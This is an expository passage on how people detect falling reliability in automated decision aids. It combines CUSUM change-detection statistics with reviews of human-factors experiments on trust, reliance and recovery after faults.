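Suppose an aid normally makes errors 10 per cent of the time, and the observer wants to know whether the rate has risen to 30 per cent. An error is three times as likely at the higher rate, so each error adds $\ln 3$, or 1.10, to a running sum. A correct output is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts 0.25. Whenever the sum would fall below zero, the observer resets it to zero. In symbols,

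$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right)$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of the outcome before and after the change. The observer declares a change when the sum reaches an alarm level, here 3. Starting from zero, three errors in a row are enough, while five correct outputs cancel a single error. Because of the reset, a long good record cannot build up credit that hides a later fault, as it does for someone who averages the whole record.

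*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states that if the observer knows both error rates, no other method with false alarms at least as rare has a shorter average delay than this method in the worst case. The worst case means the least favorable timing of the change and the least favorable chance results before it.

A simple rule gives the approximate delay. According to Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, it approaches the alarm level divided by the average evidence per output after the change, as false alarms become very rare. If the error rate goes from $q_0$ to $q_1$, that average is

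$$D = q_1 \ln\frac{q_1}{q_0} + (1-q_1)\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

The table applies this to an error rate that jumps from 10 per cent to one of three levels, with a detector tuned to each. The simple rule is not exact at an alarm level as low as 3, partly because it ignores the resets, so the table also gives closer estimates. The last column uses alarm levels adjusted so that all three detectors raise false alarms equally often.

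| Error rate after the jump | Evidence per output | Delay by the simple rule | Closer estimate of the delay | Outputs between false alarms | Delay with a false alarm every 250 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.154 | 20 | 17 | 250 | 17 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 68 | 53 | 640 | 37 |
| 15% | 0.012 | 245 | 180 | 1,800 | 70 |

When the change is half as large, each output provides less than a third as much evidence of it. At three claims a day, an ideal clerk would detect the jump to 30 per cent in about six working days and the jump to 15 per cent in about three months. Part of that difference comes from the fixed alarm level, which makes false alarms much rarer for the detector tuned to small changes. If false alarms were equally frequent, the smaller jump would take about four times as long to detect as the larger one, rather than more than ten times.

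The review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls this trade-off between false alarms and delay the central problem in designing such methods. A cautious observer can make false alarms much rarer with a fairly small increase in delay. For the jump to 30 per cent, raising the alarm level from 3 to 4 lengthens the delay from about 17 outputs to about 23, while the average interval between false alarms grows from about 250 outputs to about 750. The length of the delay in time depends on how fast the outputs come. In the review's example, a delay of 60 observations lasts two months at one observation a day, but one second at 60 a second.

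Many organisations check accuracy in batches, such as a monthly percentage, which also delays detection. Reynolds and Stoumbos found that a CUSUM on single right-or-wrong outcomes detects a change substantially faster than the traditional chart of the percentage wrong in each batch. It also does better than a CUSUM applied to the batches.

### Detecting a gradual rise in errors

If the error rate instead rises steadily from 10 to 30 per cent over 100 outputs, while the detector remains tuned to a jump to 30, correct outputs at first subtract more from the sum on average than errors add. This is because an error rate of 12 or 15 per cent is closer to 10 than to 30. Errors add more than correct outputs subtract only after the rate passes 18.6 per cent, at about the 43rd output. If every outcome equalled its average, the sum would stay at zero until then and need another 47 outputs to reach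 3. The delay would be 90 outputs, compared with 20 for the sudden jump, and the aid would have made about 8 extra errors, compared with 4.

Chance shortens the delay considerably, because a cluster of errors can trigger the alarm while the error rate is still rising. With chance included, the average delay for the gradual rise is closer to 55 outputs than 90, compared with 17 for the jump. Some of the early alarms are due as much to luck as to the decline. An ideal detector still needs roughly three times as many outputs to find a slow decline, but the aid makes only about four extra errors in that time, compared with about three for the jump. The delta rule gave similar results by a different method.

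A detector tuned to a sudden jump is not the best one for a gradual rise. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli develop a detector for changes that grow after they begin, with the early phase of a pandemic wave as their main example. For each of a limited range of recent starting points, it compares the outcomes with those expected by now if the change had begun then. The observer needs some idea of how the decline will unfold, although another version can estimate part of that from the data.

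The same analysis covers changes that fade, as when an aid slowly recovers from a fault. Each new output then provides less evidence of the fault than the last. If the evidence shrinks slowly enough, the total still grows enough to trigger an alarm eventually. But if the evidence per output is inversely proportional to the time since the fault, the total grows too slowly to guarantee good detection. A user who never noticed such a fault may have had too little evidence to detect it.

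All of these detectors use information that most users lack. Liang and colleagues note that in practice people can often estimate how a system behaved before a change but rarely know fully how it will behave afterwards. A new user of an aid may not know its reliability before the change either. Statisticians treat this case separately, for instance in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012).

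### Checking only some of the outputs

So far the observer has learned whether every output was right. Suppose instead that a user checks a fraction $f$ of outputs, chosen at random. After a sudden drop, each check provides as much evidence as it would if the user checked every output, so the user needs the same number of checks. If that number averages $n$, the user needs an average of $n/f$ outputs to detect the drop. When the user checks one output in five, a delay of 17 outputs becomes 85. At three claims a day, the clerk's delay grows from six working days to nearly six weeks.

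The delta rule behaves in the same way. The user revises the estimate only after a check, so the total of unexpected errors becomes

$$\sum_t e_t = \frac{\hat r_0 - \hat r_N}{\alpha f}$$

If reliability falls from 90 to 60 per cent and the user checks one output in five, the total is 30 errors instead of 6. The user sees about six of them and misses the rest.

Sparse checking delays detection proportionally less when the decline is slow, because the aid keeps getting worse between checks and each later check is more informative. If chance variation is ignored, checking one output in five lengthens the CUSUM delay from 20 to 98 outputs for a sudden drop and from 90 to 169 for a slow decline. The slow decline still takes longer to detect, but about 1.7 times as long rather than 4.5 times.

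This result depends on checking randomly chosen outputs. Someone who checks only outputs that look odd may detect a decline sooner if the new errors look odd, and much later if they look normal.

### People compared with the ideal

The calculations show that if errors jump from 10 to 30 per cent and the user can tolerate a false alarm every 250 outputs, even a fully attentive user needs about 17 outputs to gather enough evidence of the change. Checking only one output in five, at random, adds another 68 because of the user's situation or habits. Only a delay beyond this total of about 85 outputs suggests a problem with how the person handles the evidence.

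Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, measured this last part. They showed people a series of red and blue balls drawn by a computer. The computer started with a mostly red bin, and before any draw it could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew how likely a switch was and how much the mix of colours differed between the bins. The researchers could therefore calculate the ideal response to each ball and compare it with what people did.

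In their first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago completed 18 rounds, estimating after each of ten balls the probability that a switch had occurred. The chance of a switch before each draw was between 2 and 20 per cent, and the share of the main colour in each bin was 60, 75 or 90 per cent. Where switches were most likely and the colours most informative, the median ideal increase after a blue ball was 23 points, but people raised their estimates by about 12. Where switches were rarest and the colours least informative, the ideal increase was about 6 points and people raised their estimates by about 2. People underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, and the shortfall was largest where switches were frequent and the colours informative.

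Random error might have produced some of this pattern, since someone who should answer 100 per cent can err only downwards. In a second experiment, with 32 students, Massey and Wu therefore chose the series so that the ideal answer was always close to 40, 50 or 60 per cent. People still overreacted where change was rare and signals were noisy, and underreacted where change was frequent and signals were precise. Massey and Wu attribute this to *system neglect*, meaning that people respond mainly to the outcomes they see and too little to the process that produces them. In CUSUM terms, people add nearly the same amount to the sum for every error, whether they should add 1.10 or only 0.41.

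A third experiment replaced the probability scale with a choice. Fifty students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct answer. They were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the ideal strategy, and changed their predictions about 42 per cent more often than that strategy would. An ideal player predicts blue as soon as the blue bin is the more likely source. When switches were rare and the colours uninformative, students first predicted blue when the true chance of a switch was 11 per cent on average, but when switches were frequent and the colours informative, they waited until it was 90 per cent.

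A well-established aid probably resembles the conditions with rare changes and noisy signals, because its reliability seldom shifts and one right or wrong answer is weak evidence of a change. The second and third experiments suggest that its users should be prone to false alarms, concluding from a few unlucky errors that the aid has broken. The first experiment, however, found underreaction even under those conditions, which fits better with the common picture of the complacent user. Massey and Wu suggest that people who answer on a scale start from their previous answer and adjust it too little, whereas a choice between two colours allows no small adjustments. If the same holds for automation, users' trust ratings could change too little while their decisions to accept or reject advice change too readily.

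Participants in the experiments also knew that a change might come and knew its size and probability, while most users of an aid have to guess all of this. Every change was a single jump, so applying system neglect to a slow decline is an extrapolation. Practice within the session reduced the bias somewhat, mostly in the first few rounds, but did not remove it.

*Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* also compared people with an ideal observer. Its 96 participants tracked two kinds of hidden quantity that changed without warning. When each observation was a number scattered around the hidden value, their estimates correlated at 0.96 with the best estimates possible from the same observations. When they had to infer a probability from a series of binary outcomes, the correlation was 0.80. Scarce evidence alone does not explain the lower correlation,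 because the ideal observer had the same evidence. Reliability is also a probability, and users normally have to infer it from outcomes that are either right or wrong.

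## Sudden drops and what follows them

Jack Hutchinson, Luke Strickland, Simon Farrell and Shayne Loft ran the three ship classification experiments that *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* later used to compare learning models. In the third, the aid's reliability fell and later recovered, both without notice, so the results can show how a temporary fault affects later estimates.

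### Three experiments with changing reliability

| Experiment | Group | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| First | High start | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| First | Low start | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| Second | High start | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 ships each |
| Second | Low start | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 ships each |
| Second | Constant | 75% for 160 ships |
| Third | Small drop | 90% for 40 ships, 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
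| Third | Medium drop | 90% for 40 ships, 50% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| Third | Large drop | 90% for 40 ships, 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

Each student in the large-drop group saw four errors in 40 ships, then 28 in the next 40. In the small-drop group, the count rose from four to 12.

On average, students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability after each change, but lagged behind and did not fully reach it during the session. The most recent ship also had a large effect on their estimates. Most earlier studies asked for an estimate only after a block of outputs, which made this effect hard to see.

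*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports the second and third experiments. Participants' estimates did not match the aid's true reliability even in the first phase, before any change. In the third experiment, the researchers told students at the start that the aid had been right 90 per cent of the time, but the starting estimates in the best-fitting learning model averaged only 77 to 84 per cent, depending on the group. Some of the gap between estimated and true reliability after a drop may therefore have little to do with the drop.

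Hutchinson and colleagues also found that a period of low reliability lowered students' later estimates, even after the aid had become highly reliable again, and they describe this effect as durable. Slow learning alone would produce some of it. At 0.04, the average slow learning rate in the large-drop group, an estimate of 89 just before the drop would fall to about 42 by the end of the low-reliability period. It would recover to about 80 after 40 ships at the restored 90 per cent, and to 88 after 80 ships. This calculation leaves out chance and the fast half of the two-speed rule, but it suggests that slow learning could explain much of the effect. To show that students had permanently lowered their opinion of the aid, researchers would need to find a deficit that stops shrinking.

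In the small-drop group, by contrast, the average slow rate was only 0.01, and the same calculation lowers the estimate by about four points during the drop, from 81 to 78 after rounding. An estimate that hardly falls can quickly return to its old level, so a quick recovery can mean that the user never registered the fault.

### From perceived reliability to accepting advice

For each ship, the student first chose a classification and rated the probability that it was right. The aid's recommendation then appeared, and the student accepted or rejected it. The researchers could therefore compare, on the same scale, how reliable the student thought the aid was and how confident the student was without it. Students were more likely to accept advice when perceived reliability was higher than their confidence in their own classification.

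If both numbers are accurate, accepting advice in exactly those cases gives the most correct answers. But a mistake in either can lead to a bad choice. The clerk, who gets 75 per cent of claims right alone, should stop using the program when its reliability falls to 60 per cent. A clerk who notices the fall but wrongly believes that working alone gives only 55 per cent will keep using it.

The comparison also means that acceptance need not change in step with perceived reliability. Suppose a student's confidence varies evenly from 50 to 100 per cent across ships, and the student follows the rule strictly. At a perceived reliability of 90, the student accepts advice on 80 per cent of ships. At 70 the figure is 40 per cent, and at 50 it is zero. A further fall in perceived reliability, from 50 to 30, changes nothing. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

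Hutchinson and colleagues found that after students experienced low reliability, their acceptance of advice and their perceived reliability diverged. The acceptance rule and the task could each explain some of this. There were six types of ship, so a guess would be right about one time in six if all types were equally common. A student who had no idea would therefore do better to accept the advice of an aid that was right only 30 per cent of the time than to guess. Accepting a recommendation that matches one's own answer also does not indicate trust in the aid. An organisation that records only how often its staff accept an aid's advice may therefore misjudge what they believe about it, especially after a drop in reliability.

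### Why use can change late and then all at once

In the ship task, students made a new decision for every ship. Operators of a plant or a vehicle more often leave a system in automatic or manual mode until they have a reason to change. Gao and Lee (2006) modelled this kind of use in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. They started from decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person's preference builds up over time and leads to a choice when it crosses a threshold.

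The model works in three steps. The operator first updates a belief $B$ about the automation's true capability $C$, then adjusts trust $T$ towards that belief, and finally compares trust with self-confidence $SC$, which the model updates in the same way from beliefs about manual control. Without the random terms, the equations are

$$B_n = B_{n-1} + \frac{1}{b}\,(C_{n-1} - B_{n-1})$$

$$T_n = (1-s)\,T_{n-1} + s\,B_n$$

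$$P_n = T_n - SC_n$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the display shows capability perfectly and larger if it shows it poorly, and $s$ is the weight of new information. The operator switches from automatic to manual control when the preference $P$ falls below $-\theta$, and switches back only when it rises above $+\theta$. Between the two thresholds, the operator keeps the current mode.

The table shows an operator whose self-confidence stays at 75 while the automation's capability falls suddenly from 90 to 30. The settings ($b=2$, $s=0.5$ and a threshold of 27 points) are ones that Gao and Lee used.

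| Trial after the drop | Belief | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Control in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 90 | 15 | Automatic |
| 1 | 60 | 75 | 0 | Automatic |
| 2 | 45 | 60 | −15 | Automatic |
| 3 | 38 | 49 | −26 | Automatic |
| 4 | 34 | 41 | −34 | Manual |

By the second trial the operator already trusts the automation less than manual control, but keeps using it. On the fourth trial the operator goes from using it fully to not using it at all, although trust has fallen by only about eight points since the third. Someone who saw only the operator's choices would find no sign of declining trust until then.

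A smaller drop might not cause a switch. If capability falls from 90 to 60, the preference settles at −15, well short of the threshold, and the operator stays with automation that is 15 points worse than manual control. The same inertia can keep an operator from returning to the automation after a repair. Suppose the operator has switched to manual and capability then returns to 90. The preference settles at +15, as it was before the fault, but the operator now needs +27 to switch back. Trust has recovered completely, but the operator stays with manual control. The full model also includes random variation, which would eventually cause many operators to switch in both cases.

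Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. On two of the three days, faults affected either the automatic or the manual controls for ten trials and grew larger as the trials went on. Participants nearly always used automatic control for a whole trial or not at all. As the automation's faults grew, more participants switched to manual control. Average use of the automation would therefore have fallen gradually even though individual operators changed abruptly.

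The model explained between 74 and 79 per cent of the variance in use across the four conditions. In the condition that Gao and Lee examined most closely, it explained only 6 per cent with a threshold of zero, because simulated operators kept swapping between modes, and 4 per cent with a threshold of 70 points, because they never changed their initial choice. Gao and Lee chose some of the settings by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the model can reproduce the pattern, but it would have to be tested on new data to show that it can predict one.

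The model also offers a reason why use recovers in some systems and not in others. Lee and See noted that people can observe some kinds of automation without using them, but can observe other kinds only by using them. In simulations of both kinds, operators behaved alike until the fault ended. After that, those who could observe the automation from manual mode noticed that it had recovered and began using it again. The others had no new evidence, and many stayed with manual control. Gao and Lee suggest that this may be why trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's pump experiment, while participants in two other studies promptly went back to their automation.

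### What several errors in a row do to trust

An operator sees a fall in reliability only as errors that come closer together. In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017) measured how much trust people lose when errors follow one another. Their 21 participants acted as quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. A monitor marked each glass as good or faulty, the participant decided whether to pass or examine it, and the screen then showed its true condition. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every glass, and the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1.

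The session had four blocks of 30 glasses. The monitor was always right in the first block, and right 90, 80 or 70 per cent of the time in the others, in random order. Participants knew that each block used a different monitor, so they did not see one monitor suddenly get worse. Their ratings at the start of the later blocks were all around 0.6, so they seem to have judged each monitor afresh. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how trust in a new aid forms than of how people respond when a familiar aid gets worse.

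One error lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. The third error therefore lowered trust by about 0.26, more than either of the first two. Under a delta rule with a single learning rate, each successive error should lower trust by less, because it closes the same fraction of a smaller gap between trust and the outcome. The larger third drop fits better with the idea that people switch to faster learning when errors cluster. However, runs of three were rare. If errors occurred at random, there would have been only about 20 such runs in the whole experiment, most of them with the least accurate monitor.

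Correct verdicts raised trust by less than errors lowered it, and they soon stopped adding to it. Four in a row raised trust by 0.203 and five by 0.205. Errors also lowered trust less later in a block than at the beginning. Trust in the monitors that were right 80 and 90 per cent of the time levelled off after 20 to 25 glasses, while trust in the 70 per cent monitor declined over most of the block. Yu and colleagues infer that the minimum accuracy an aid needs to keep its users' trust is between 70 and 80 per cent. That minimum probably depends on the task, because a forecaster of rare events could be useful at a much lower accuracy.

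Yu and colleagues also argue that a system could infer its user's trust from the user's behaviour, which seems to conflict with the divergence that Hutchinson and colleagues found. Once trust had levelled off, its correlation with reliance was 0.92 for the 90 per cent monitor, 0.86 for the 80 per cent monitor and 0.76 for the 70 per cent monitor. But the inspectors never saw a glass before deciding, so they had no judgement of their own to compare with the monitor's. Self-confidence, one of the main reasons reliance can differ from trust, therefore could not affect their decisions. The trust and reliance curves were also moving averages over ten trials, and such smoothing tends to raise correlations. Even so, the correlation was lowest for the least reliable monitor, which is consistent with the ship experiments.

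### Drops at different moments

Robots allow a person to take back part of the control when performance falls. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that drops in reliability affected trust, when and how often people switched the robot's level of autonomy, and how people rated their own performance. Participants' trust was more strongly related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that operators partly regained trust while their pump was still faulty.

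The timing of a drop also seems to matter, but a trust rating given at the end of a run is a poor way to test this. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, point out that such a rating hides what happened during the run and can be biased by the run's first and last moments. A person whose trust collapsed early and then recovered could give the same final rating as someone whose trust never changed.

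In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) had participants rate their trust as they watched recordings of a self-driving car passing ten junctions. Participants could press a key to show that they wanted to take over. In one version of the drive, the car braked late and hard at the sixth and tenth junctions. Average trust started at about 77, rose a little over the first five junctions and dropped at the sixth. It then climbed again, but more slowly than at the start, and fell less at the second hard stop than at the first.

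Individual participants differed widely from these averages. Liu and colleagues sorted 138 of the participants into two groups by the pattern of their trust ratings over time. The "confident" group started with more trust, lost it more slowly when the car drove badly, and had higher trust afterwards. The "skeptical" group started with less trust and lost it faster, and in extreme cases a person's trust stayed low throughout. The same fault can therefore reduce one user's trust briefly and another's lastingly, and a study with few participants could find either result by chance.

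### Full and partial recovery

Some of the clearest cases of trust recovering fully come from a driving simulator. Thirty-one people travelled along a motorway in a simulated car that steered and overtook by itself, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each overtaking manoeuvre. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned halfway through: it gave a visual and an audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Average trust in this group fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. By the seventh manoeuvre it had reached 5.99, compared with 5.72 among those who had no malfunction. Because the groups were so small, the data do not rule out a lasting loss of up to about 0.4 points.

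A second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether information could prevent the dip. Some participants learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. They also saw this happen in a practice drive. When the car malfunctioned, trust among the 12 people with this preparation fell from 5.75 to 5.67, then rose to 5.83. Among the 11 without it, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13, then rose to 5.55. The warning did not noticeably lower trust at the outset.

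The prepared group had both an explanation and a rehearsal, and either could have protected their trust. Participants in the first experiment had also all seen a malfunction during practice, but they were given no reason for it, and their trust still dipped. The explanation therefore probably mattered more than the rehearsal, though comparing two small experiments can only suggest this.

An explanation may work by changing what people infer from a fault. A driver who knows that a white lorry caused the stop can infer little from it about the car's reliability on an empty road. Without an explanation, the driver has to consider that the whole system may have become worse. The students in the ship experiments could not explain the errors, because the errors were unrelated to the features of the ships.

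The bad periods also differed greatly in length. The simulated car failed once and signalled the failure, whereas the ship aid made 12 to 28 unexplained errors in 40 decisions. If people update their estimate of reliability after each outcome, more errors lower the estimate further, and it then has to rise more to recover. A single failure is also weak evidence that reliability has changed, so the driving results cannot show how people would respond if the car began to fail every few miles.

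Repeated takeover requests had some effect on trust even when the car worked as designed. In the first driving experiment, the car twice reached the limits of what it could handle and asked the driver to take over. Trust dipped after the first request and then recovered. After the second request, it fell in both groups and was lower still one manoeuvre later, at 5.50 among people who had experienced the malfunction and 5.02 among those who had not. The experiment ended there, so it is unclear whether trust would have recovered again.

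Feedback is another possible reason for the different results. The ship students learned the right answer every time, which should have helped them notice both the fault and the repair. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, by contrast, trust ratings did not change significantly between blocks, whether the aid was getting better or worse. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, 80 people saw the true answer after every trial, which was expected to make their trust follow reliability. People can also judge reliability before they have gathered enough evidence, as participants did with a robot in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes*, a virtual-reality experiment from 2024.

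Partial recovery can be reasonable. The aid in the large-drop group identified about 75 per cent of the ships correctly over the whole session, so a student who answered 75 at the end would have summarised the session correctly but underestimated the aid's current reliability by 15 points. A user who has seen one unexplained fault also has some reason to expect another. In the second ship experiment, the aid's reliability fell from 95 per cent to 55, returned to 95, and fell to 55 again 40 ships later. A student whose estimate stayed below 95 after the first repair would have been too pessimistic for those 40 ships, but closer to the truth when the aid failed again.

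## Small and gradual declines in decision aids

In the ship experiments, each drop in the aid's reliability was at least 15 percentage points. Many real declines are smaller. An aid that goes from 90 to 85 per cent makes one extra error in every 20 outputs, which a user could easily put down to bad luck. In 2026, Cheng Tan, Xiaodong Xu and Liang Ma of Tsinghua University published an experiment on whether people notice unannounced declines of this size. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) then reanalysed the data to estimate how large a decline must be before people report it.

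### Sixty people looking for scratches

The 60 participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. Each completed 12 scenarios, which began with a training phase, usually of 60 outputs, to learn how reliable the aid was. During training, the aid was right either 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Over the next 100 outputs, its reliability was the same, 5 points lower or 10 points lower, and no message announced a change. Participants verified every output and were asked to press a "Failure" button as soon as they judged that the aid had become less reliable than in training and was staying that way.

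The original study found that people reported larger declines earlier and more accurately than smaller ones. When the aid's reliability started at 90 per cent, people reported declines later but more accurately than when it started at 75 per cent.

For the reanalysis, Tan and colleagues noted whether each participant had pressed the button by output 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They then fitted a curve for the probability $P$ of having reported a failure by that point:

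$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bL)}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss of reliability in points. The number $a$ reflects how readily people report a failure when nothing has changed, and $b$ reflects how much each point of loss increases that tendency. The threshold, the loss at which $P$ reaches 50 per cent, is $-a/b$. After 100 outputs with an aid that started at 75 per cent, $a$ was −0.788 and $b$ was 0.312, so the threshold was about 2.5 points.

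| Outputs monitored | Threshold from a 75% start | Threshold from a 90% start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.16 points | 15.67 points |
| 40 | 10.14 points | 9.65 points |
| 60 | 6.44 points | 7.12 points |
| 80 | 4.14 points | 5.62 points |
| 100 | 2.52 points | 4.59 points |

The longer people watched, the smaller the loss they needed before reporting a decline. The two columns differ clearly only at 80 and 100 outputs. Both thresholds at 20 outputs, and the one at 40 from a 75 per cent start, are extrapolated, because they are larger than any loss that participants experienced. The experiment does show that early reports were rare. Even after a 10-point loss, the fitted curves give a typical participant only a 14 per cent chance of reporting it within 20 outputs.

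Tan and colleagues link the higher thresholds when reliability starts at 90 per cent to users' expectations. In their view, a good early record makes people more cautious about reporting a failure and more likely to treat the first errors as random fluctuation.

### Detection and readiness to report

A threshold of 2.52 points over 100 outputs means two or three more errors than the usual 25. If errors occur at random, the number of errors an unchanged aid makes in 100 outputs has a standard deviation of more than four. Nobody could reliably distinguish two or three extra errors from that random variation, so the low threshold must partly reflect something other than skill at detection.

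The fitted curves show what it is. They give these chances that a typical participant has reported a failure by output 100:

| Starting reliability | No loss | 5-point loss | 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

With the less reliable aid, 31 per cent of typical participants would report a failure that had not happened, compared with 9 per cent with the more reliable aid. A small loss of reliability is enough to raise the first figure to 50 per cent, but raising the second to 50 takes a larger loss, even if people are equally good at noticing declines in both aids.

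A standard correction for guessing removes most of this effect. It sets the threshold at the loss of reliability that leads half of the people who would not otherwise have reported a failure to report one. At 100 outputs, the corrected thresholds are about 4.6 points for a starting reliability of 75 per cent and 4.9 points for 90 per cent, which reduces the difference from 2.07 points to about 0.3. At 80 outputs, they are 5.7 and 5.9 points. The correction assumes that people's false reports are unrelated to their ability to detect real declines, which may not be quite true when they are all watching the same errors.

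People were also better at telling a real decline from no decline when the aid had started at 90 per cent. A 5-point loss then multiplied the odds of reporting a decline by about 13, compared with about 5 when the aid had started at 75 per cent. Statistical theory predicts a difference in this direction, because errors are rarer with the better aid. A few extra errors therefore stand out more, and each output provides nearly twice as much evidence of a 5-point loss.

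To judge how well people used that evidence, we can compare them with a hypothetical observer who knows the aid's starting reliability exactly, counts its errors over all 100 outputs, and makes false reports as often as the typical participant. If errors occur at random, this observer would detect a 5-point loss about 73 per cent of the time from a 75 per cent start and 57 per cent of the time from a 90 per cent start. The typical participant detected it 68 and 55 per cent of the time. If the experimenters instead fixed the number of errors in each scenario, a careful counter could have done much better. On the random-error figures, users of the more reliable aid do not seem to have handled the evidence any worse than users of the less reliable one. They mainly wanted more evidence before they pressed the button, as the slower but more accurate reports in the original study also suggest.

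Whether this caution is a fault depends on the setting. A 31 per cent rate of false reports would be very expensive if each press of the button stopped a production line, but it might be acceptable if an undetected scratch could injure someone.

Individuals differed widely in their readiness to report. For an aid that stayed at 75 per cent reliability, the model predicts that someone one standard deviation more ready to report than the typical participant has a 75 per cent chance of reporting a failure by the end, while someone one standard deviation less ready has a 6 per cent chance. The difference between the typical participant and the readier one is larger than the effect of a 5-point loss in reliability. If an organisation relies on its staff to report declines, the reports may therefore depend more on who is on duty than on the aid's reliability.

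The thresholds are probably more uncertain than the published intervals indicate. Tan and colleagues turned 720 scenarios into 3,600 data points by looking at each scenario five times. The five data points from a scenario are far from independent, because someone who has reported a failure by output 40 has also reported it by output 60. The model allows for differences between people, but not for this dependence within a scenario.

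### From a small drop to a slow decline

The phone-screen aid's decline was small but sudden. Its reliability dropped once, by 5 or 10 points from its training level, and did not fall further. Applying the results to a gradual decline requires an assumption about how people combine errors over time.

The simplest assumption is that whether people report a decline depends only on the total number of extra errors. An aid whose reliability falls steadily from 90 to 80 per cent over 100 outputs makes about five extra errors, as many as one that drops at once to 85 per cent. A typical participant would then have a 55 per cent chance of reporting the gradual 10-point decline by its end, compared with 94 per cent for a sudden 10-point drop. But people may give recent errors more weight, as most of the students in the ship experiments did. In that case, the chance of reporting the gradual decline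 would be higher than 55 per cent, because most of its errors come late.

The participants also had advantages that the insurance clerk lacks. They had just seen the aid at its original level, they knew that it might get worse, and watching for a decline was part of their task. The clerk, at three difficult claims a day, would need nearly seven weeks to see 100 outputs, and nobody would have asked the clerk to compare this month's program with last month's.

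The type of error could matter too. In half of the phone-screen scenarios, the aid's errors were false alarms (reports of scratches on good screens), and in the other half they were misses. The fitted curves combine the two, so the thresholds do not show which kind of decline is harder to detect.

If false alarms and misses affect trust differently, part of the reason may be how visible they are. A false alarm is easy to notice, but a user may never find out about a miss, such as a fraud that the clerk's program lets through.

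*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), in the journal *Human Factors*, examines how perceived reliability is affected by how noticeable an aid's errors are and how much experience users have with it. It distinguishes the sensitivity of users' estimates from their calibration. Estimates are sensitive if they are higher for more reliable aids, even if they do not match the true figures. A clerk who estimates a program's reliability at 75 per cent when it is 90, and at 45 when it has fallen to 60, is badly calibrated both times but has registered the whole 30-point fall. Users need sensitivity to notice a decline, and comparing a single estimate with the true figure cannot show whether they have it.

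### Quick judgements of a robot arm

The phone-screen participants could take up to 100 outputs to decide. People may stop much sooner when they choose how long to watch. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) had 20 students watch a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins, one object every four seconds. The arm was right 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Students pressed a button once they felt sure of its reliability, which then either stayed the same or jumped at once to one of the other two levels.

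The student pressed again after noticing a change and once more when confident about the new level, then reported whether reliability had gone up or down. At each stage, the student could also answer that nothing had changed. Each student did this 27 times. The arm's appearance, sounds and movements varied so that it would seem like a new robot each time. Ten extra rounds with other reliability levels made the three main levels harder to learn.

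Students thought they noticed a change after a median of four or five objects. They felt sure of the new level after five to seven, depending on the condition. They named the direction correctly in 67 per cent of rounds with a 50-point change and 48 per cent of rounds with a 25-point change. When nothing had changed, they were right only 36 per cent of the time, so in most of these rounds they reported a change that had not happened. Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time.

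Furuya and colleagues compared these results with a simple counting strategy, but their benchmark overstates how well that strategy can do. When the arm dropped from 75 to 50 per cent, they counted five or fewer correct placements out of seven as evidence of a fall, which gives a success rate of 94 per cent. When the arm stayed at 75 per cent, they counted exactly five out of seven as evidence of no change. An observer can't draw both conclusions from the same result. An observer who reported a fall only after four or fewer correct placements would detect the drop 77 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report a fall 24 per cent of the time when the arm stayed at 75 per cent. The students detected this drop in 54 per cent of rounds, which is still well below 77 per cent.

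The size of the change made no clear difference to how long the students watched. They seem to have stopped after a few objects regardless of what these showed, whereas an efficient observer would have spent longer on doubtful cases. Students who took longer to answer tended to be right more often. A longer delay in this experiment therefore did not necessarily mean poor detection, and judging the students by speed alone would have ranked some of the least accurate highest.

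In the phone-screen task, people often went a long time without reporting a small decline, while in the robot task they reported changes on very little evidence. Being asked to look for a change could explain much of this difference. Reliability changed in two-thirds of the main rounds with the robot, and students who came to expect changes would have had reason to report them freely. In most workplaces, an aid's reliability stays the same from one day to the next, and few people are watching for a change to report.

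### How a good record reduces checking

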